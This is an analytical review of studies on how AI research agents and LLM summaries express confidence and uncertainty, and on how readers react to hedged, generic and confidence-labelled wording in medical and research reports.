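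The search model from *SafeWork-R1* (2025) repeatedly reasons about the information it has, searches the web and reads a promising result. Its training rewarded it subject to a minimum value for a confidence measure. As the search proceeds, a part of the model trained to predict confidence produces a new score. Yuan and colleagues intend the score to rise when new evidence supports the current conclusion and to fall when evidence is missing or contradictory.

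They illustrate this with a report on three investors, including Duan Yongping, a Chinese businessman. After a first search on Duan's principles, the agent's confidence was 3. It then opened a page listing three rules (no short selling, no borrowing, no investing in what you don't understand), and its confidence rose to 8. But the page contained only one sentence, which had already appeared word for word in the search results. The same was true of every page the agent opened in this example. Its scores were 3, 5, 4 and 3 after searches, and 8, 6 and 7 after reading pages. In this case at least, confidence seems to have depended more on whether the agent had just searched or read a page than on new evidence.

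The calibration test used questions from xBench-DeepSearch, a benchmark for web research. The agent's search model had a normalised ECE of 0.34, compared with 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for the worst model tested. Yuan and colleagues call this "notably low", but they give no margin of error for the 0.02 lead over Claude Sonnet 4 and do not explain the normalisation. If the figure is on the usual scale, the model's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 34 percentage points on average.

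The paper also did not test calibration on finished reports, where the scores may mean something different. The agent's answer about Duan's principles had a single score of 7, while the sentences in the matching section of the report have scores of 8 and 6. The paper does not explain how the 7 became an 8 and a 6. It says confidence in the report is highest for claims backed by solid data, and gives Warren Buffett's investment in Coca-Cola as an example. But the report's sentence giving Coca-Cola's exact share of his company's portfolio has a score of 3, which is low by the paper's own thresholds.

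The abstract states that the method "significantly increases user trust", but the paper reports no user study. Its evidence is benchmark scores and a comparison of one report with reports from two commercial systems. In a test of report quality on 100 research tasks, the agent scored 34.1, below all seven dedicated research agents tested, which scored 38.2 to 48.9.

Even a well-run study showing that confidence scores increase readers' trust would not show that the scores are calibrated. Readers might place more trust in a report that gives every sentence a 9 for confidence than in one with calibrated scores. Well-calibrated scores should make readers trust some sentences less, so a useful study would measure whether readers accept more of the true claims and fewer of the false ones.

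### Labels based on study design and agreement

A rule-based label describes the strength of the evidence, which makes it closer in purpose to a GRADE rating. Bâra and Oprea (2026), in *Too much evidence, too little time*, present a system called SCEPTER that takes a description of a patient, searches PubMed and recommends up to five actions. An LLM extracts claims from the abstracts and records each study's design and the direction of its result. The system then applies fixed rules:

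| Step | Rule | Result for the five trials |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | Multiply a claim's quality score by 1.00 for a meta-analysis, 0.90 for a randomised trial, 0.70 for a cohort study or 0.25 for expert opinion | 0.90 for every trial |
| Contradiction | Flag two claims if they have similar wording and opposing results | Small and large trials flagged, if the wording is similar enough |
| Agreement | Divide the number of claims on the larger side by the total | 3/5, or 0.60, in favour of the drug |
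| Label | "Strong" if at least two randomised trials or meta-analyses support the recommendation, "Moderate" if the support is mainly observational, "Weak" if it is mainly case reports or opinion | Strong |

The evidence in the five-trial example, which rates as low certainty under GRADE, would therefore qualify for a "Strong" label. Two supporting trials are enough, regardless of their size or how many other trials disagree. Bâra and Oprea write that the agreement score also informs the label, but they give no rule for lowering the label when trials disagree. The system does pass contradictions to the LLM that writes the accompanying summary, so a doctor might read about the large trials below the misleading label.

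The wording of the extracted claims also affects the result. Before counting, the system merges claims whose wording is at least 80% similar. If the claims from trials A, B and C are nearly identical, and so are those from D and E, five claims become two, and the agreement falls from 0.60 to 0.50. The merging rule also ignores direction, so "The drug had an effect on hospital admissions in adults over one year" and the same sentence with "no effect" could be similar enough to merge, which would hide the contradiction.

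Bâra and Oprea tested the system on 150 cases from a university counselling service, involving problems such as anxiety and poor sleep. On average, it reduced 576 papers to seven main claims and three recommendations, and found six pairs of contradictory claims. Five psychologists rated the results from 1 to 5. Their average ratings were 4.9 for the adequacy of the evidence, 4.9 for the usefulness of the contradictions and 5.0 for time saved.

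These ratings suggest that the psychologists liked the system, but nobody compared its labels with those in systematic reviews or clinical guidelines. The number of contradictions also depended on a search setting. In one case, raising the minimum relevance of papers from 0.15 to 0.30 increased the number of contradictory pairs from one to eight.

With fixed rules, a reader can see why a recommendation got its label and object to it, whereas it is much harder to find out why a trained model gave a sentence a 7. A developer could also correct the rules, for example by weighting trials by precision and lowering the label when large trials disagree.

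### When every sentence is true

A report can also mislead although each of its sentences deserves a high score. Suppose an agent finds trials A, B and C, misses D and E, and writes:

> Trial A found 33% fewer hospital admissions with the drug than with a placebo, Trial B found 26% fewer, and Trial C found 30% fewer. All three results were statistically significant. Pooled, the trials give a reduction of 29%, with a 95% interval from 15% to 41%.

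Every sentence is true, and the agent could rightly give each a confidence of 98%. The expected calibration error (ECE) would be 0.02. Averaging the five scores, or taking the lowest, would give the whole report 98%. But a reader would expect the drug to cut admissions by nearly a third, while the five trials combined show a reduction of 8%, which is compatible with no effect.

None of the scoring methods would reliably catch this. LoVeC's reward averages over the sentences the model wrote, so a missing sentence doesn't lower it. Liu and Wang's reward would increase by 0.4 if the model added a true claim about trial D, but it would increase by the same amount for a true claim about where trial A took place. Missing the large trials could even raise the scores from the research agent and SCEPTER. Three results that agree would increase the agent's confidence, if it works as intended, and SCEPTER's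 agreement score would rise from 0.60 to a perfect 1. SmoothScore has the same limitation.

A final report can omit evidence that the agent found. In the investment example, the search results seemed to disagree about diversification. One described Duan as rejecting blind diversification, and another recommended diversification for ordinary investors. The agent's answer mentioned both views, but the final report's section on Duan mentions only his concentrated holdings, in a sentence with a confidence score of 8.

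A report therefore also needs an estimate of how much relevant evidence is missing. *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can provide one. Six models received the opening summary of a Wikipedia article or a machine learning survey paper and searched for the passages in the rest of it. The best results were 42.5% of the passages found for Wikipedia and 29.2% for the surveys. In a separate test, the models saw some of the passages and estimated what share of the total they had.

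Four of the six models were less accurate than someone who gave the average share every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash often rated its information as nearly complete when it had very little. The best model, GPT-oss-120b, needed an interval of 38 percentage points either side of its Wikipedia estimates to contain the true share 90% of the time. For an estimate of 50%, that interval runs from 12% to 88%. These are older or smaller models, and current ones may do better.

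Kim and colleagues count every passage equally, which would not work for trials. An agent that found A, B and C would have 60% of the trials but only 31% of the statistical weight. A list of what is missing would help more than a percentage. When the researchers showed the models each article's structure with the gaps marked, Qwen3-235B found 57.6% of the Wikipedia passages, up from 41.0%. A medical agent could get a similar list from a register of clinical trials and use its report to name the large trials whose results it had not found.

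## How readers interpret cautious and confident wording

Changing "the drug reduces admissions" to "the drug may slightly reduce admissions" improves a summary's score on several measures, but it helps readers only if their beliefs become more accurate. Experiments on readers often measure their trust in a summary or the decisions they intend to make, rather than the accuracy of their beliefs. Readers can lose trust in a summary without learning what is true, and more accurate beliefs don't always change their decisions.

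### How broadly readers take a generic sentence

LLM summaries often contain generics, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Peters and colleagues compared how 192 laypeople, 240 experts with graduate or professional degrees, and two LLMs interpreted such sentences. Most of the experts worked in psychology or biomedicine, and each LLM took the survey 50 times. The survey contained 18 one-sentence findings, six of them generic, six in the past tense, and six hedged with "might" or "the study suggests that". Each participant saw a randomly assigned form of each finding.

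Participants rated each finding from 1 to 5 on scope (from "only to the people studied" to "all people"), credibility and impact (how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it). The table shows how each group's ratings of the generic sentences differed from laypeople's.

| Group | Scope | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
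| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

A psychologist who writes a generic statement may therefore expect readers to interpret it more narrowly than the public does. Given the LLMs' high ratings, a model asked to check its own summary might not flag such a statement.

Averaged over all groups, the past tense lowered perceived scope by 0.36 points and hedging by 0.30. The past tense made findings slightly more credible (by 0.05), while hedging made them less so (by 0.14). But replacing a generic with the past tense lowered psychologists' scope ratings by 0.49 points more than laypeople's. A rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that laypeople's ratings fell by only about a quarter of a point and the LLMs' ratings hardly changed.

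Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, found no difference between generic and past-tense headlines in how broadly readers thought the findings applied. Readers did rate generic headlines as slightly more general than headlines containing the word "some". Peters and Chin-Yee's proposed instruction to report results in the past tense might therefore do little for the public. Stating the limits outright ("in adults treated for one year") looks more promising.

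Neither result shows which readers were right, because Peters and colleagues did not establish how widely each of the 18 findings applies. Laypeople's broader readings may sometimes have been the accurate ones. Peters and colleagues also acknowledge that a rating may reflect how broad a sentence sounds rather than what the reader believes.

When asked how best to report a statistically significant finding with a medium-sized effect, 64% of the human participants chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, with the justification that it was easier for non-experts to use. Many participants disliked "might", and one objected that nobody needs a study to say that something might work. Readers could object to GRADE's "may improve" for the same reason.

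### Trust in AI answers and summaries

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions. Five of the questions concerned policy debates, such as whether gun control leads to more or less crime. The researchers kept the wording of each answer the same for everyone and varied only its presentation. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the answer was accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score.

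Adding references raised trust by 0.09 points. Replacing one reference with a broken or irrelevant link made no significant difference, so readers responded more to the presence of citations than to their quality. This matters for research agents because they often cite pages they have not opened.

Another group saw answers with coloured highlighting. Green marked statements with valid references, and orange marked claims for which Li and Aral had found conflicting evidence online. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.18. Answers with only orange highlights scored 0.34 points lower on trust than answers with both colours.

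Li and Aral conclude that highlighting reduces trust whether the stated confidence is high or low, but no group saw only green, the high-confidence colour. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, orange alone would have lowered trust by about a third of a point, and the two colours together would have barely changed it. Trusting the answer less after seeing orange would be sensible, since the orange claims were the disputed ones. But Li and Aral didn't ask participants what they now believed about gun control and crime, so lower trust could mean a better grasp of the evidence or just a worse opinion of the answer. The colour key also made orange ambiguous, because it could mean that Google had found either contrary content or nothing relevant.

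The highlights did not seem to encourage careful reading. Participants who saw them spent about five seconds less per page than those who saw plain answers, and those who saw references spent about six seconds more.

Specialists' trust in a summary is no better a guide to its accuracy. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 readers with training in machine learning or a related field compared three abstracts of the same paper: the original, a version edited by a small LLM, and one the LLM wrote from the full text. Readers who had to guess an abstract's origin were right in 35 of 98 cases, about what chance would give. Readers preferred the edited version 45% of the time, and 55% of the time if they knew which was which.

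Akpinar and colleagues suggest that disclosing an LLM's involvement increases trust. On a scale from −2 to +2, trust in the edited abstracts averaged 0.83 with disclosure and 0.28 without it. But for abstracts written entirely by the LLM, the averages were almost the same (0.54 and 0.51).

They did not test whether the edited versions preserved the original claims. Belem and colleagues found that paraphrasing alone changed the certainty of at least a third of scientific findings, so readers may sometimes prefer a clearer abstract even though it is less accurate.

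### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

An experiment can measure belief properly when there is a correct answer to compare it with. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read LLMs' explanations of their answers to exam or trivia questions and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Participants could not see the probabilities the models had internally assigned to the answers.

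When readers saw the models' ordinary explanations, they generally thought the answers were more reliable than they were. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, readers would rate the correct one higher only about 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time, so the explanations left out much of the models' information about which answers were likely to be correct.

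In a second experiment, explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. Readers' confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help readers identify the correct answers.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence. They kept only the responses in which a reader happened to see "not sure" when the model's confidence was low, "somewhat sure" when it was moderate and "sure" when it was high. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better than with the ordinary explanations.

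Their decisions did not improve. On the exam questions, participants also had to choose an answer, and they chose the model's 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39%. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know enough to find a better one. They also could not decline to answer, and accurate doubt would be most useful when people have that option. For example, a doctor who learns that the evidence for a drug is weak can keep to the usual treatment without knowing whether the new one works.

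Matching words to confidence also requires a model whose confidence is accurate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study of newer systems, found that average confidence still exceeded accuracy. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. A summariser that followed its own confidence might therefore write too firmly about the most difficult bodies of evidence and too cautiously about the simplest.

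### Hedges, evidence grades and numbers

Cautious wording about weak research seems to affect readers less than the phrases Steyvers and colleagues used to express a model's doubt about its own answer. Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, randomly gave 1,727 German adults one of eight summaries of research on an invented tinnitus drug. One version said "studies show that Oroxil can reduce tinnitus", and another said "studies indicate that Oroxil may reduce tinnitus". Readers of the two versions did not differ significantly in how effective they thought the drug was.

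Stating the reasons for doubt made little difference either. One summary explained that the studies were small, that the participants had all worked in loud places, and that the manufacturer had not published all its studies. Forty-seven percent of its readers thought the drug might help, compared with 56% of those who read a version with only two of these reasons. But the version with three reasons did not differ significantly from the version with one, and readers' intentions to take the drug were about the same across versions.

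Büchter and colleagues' results may differ from Steyvers and colleagues' partly because of the study designs. Steyvers and colleagues' participants saw many explanations with different levels of confidence, which made the differences easy to notice. Büchter and colleagues' participants read one summary each, as someone asking an LLM a health question usually would. Readers who see only one summary may not notice that a different verb has made a claim sound one or two GRADE levels more certain.

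Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, compared ways of describing uncertainty to readers. They ran matching trials in the United States and Norway, with 995 participants in the final analysis. Each participant read a summary of a study on whether wearing glasses prevents Covid. The summaries described the certainty of the evidence in GRADE's language, in plain language or not at all, and either included or omitted a margin of error. Holst and colleagues checked whether participants were as sure about the benefit as the evidence justified.

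| Description of certainty | Correct, United States | Correct, Norway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 42% |
| GRADE language | 33% | 42% |
| Plain language | 37% | 53% |

Plain language also roughly doubled the odds of recognising that too little was known to be sure (odds ratio 2.05, 95% interval 1.17 to 3.57). The result for GRADE language was inconclusive (1.34, 0.79 to 2.28). Holst and colleagues conclude that plain language worked better than no description and that GRADE language did not, but this does not show that plain language works better than GRADE language. The American groups differed by only four percentage points, and with 71 to 99 people in each group, even the 11-point gap in Norway could be due to chance.

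The margin of error concerned a different belief, namely how large or small the benefit might be. Between 21% and 36% of readers who saw it picked the correct statement from four options, compared with 0% to 4% of those who did not. This comparison makes the margin of error look more helpful than it was, because readers who did not see it had no way to know the range. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time, so most readers evidently still could not interpret a margin of error.

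These figures may overstate how well people do in ordinary reading, because Holst and colleagues excluded participants who rushed or failed attention checks. These and similar exclusions removed a quarter of the American participants from the analysis.

Grades can also make readers too cautious. In *Co-design workshops to develop evidence synthesis summary formats*, a participant warned that readers may take "very low certainty" to mean that a treatment does not work. Two earlier trials cited by Holst and colleagues found that people who were told the evidence was of low quality trusted it less, thought the treatment was less effective and were less likely to adopt it. Explicit labels may therefore affect decisions more than hedged verbs do, but some readers may mistake weak evidence of benefit for evidence of no benefit. A summary could guard against this by adding a sentence such as "The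 drug may work, but the trials so far cannot show whether it does."

### Testing beliefs about conflicting studies

None of these experiments gave people an original and a corrected summary of the same conflicting studies and then compared their beliefs with the balance of evidence. Holst and colleagues come closest because their questions had correct answers, but their participants read about a single trial and had no conflicting results to weigh. Band and colleagues' calibration work does not test this either, because its readers mainly reported the probabilities stated in a paragraph.

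In Steyvers and colleagues' study, length alone raised readers' confidence, even though the longest explanations had a median of 115 words or fewer. This is a particular concern for corrected reports because the documents and instructions that reduced smoothing in Singha Roy and colleagues' experiment also made reports longer. The extra length might make readers more confident, which could cancel some of the effect of the added caveats. Readers might also stop before they reach the caveats.

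Researchers could use the five-trial example to test this directly. They would randomly assign each reader to the overstated, over-hedged or faithful summary, or to a plain table of the five results. They would then ask how likely another large trial is to find fewer admissions, and how many admissions the drug would prevent per 1,000 patients. They would compare both estimates with what the pooled analyses imply. Separately, they would ask whether the reader would take the drug, given a stated side effect.

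Like a test of smoothing, the experiment would need some reviews with strong evidence, to catch over-hedging. Researchers should also analyse doctors and laypeople separately, since Peters and colleagues found that experts and the public interpret the same sentence differently. With a fifth group, they could test whether people who read a one-sentence version of the faithful summary form beliefs as accurate as those who read the longer version with numbers.
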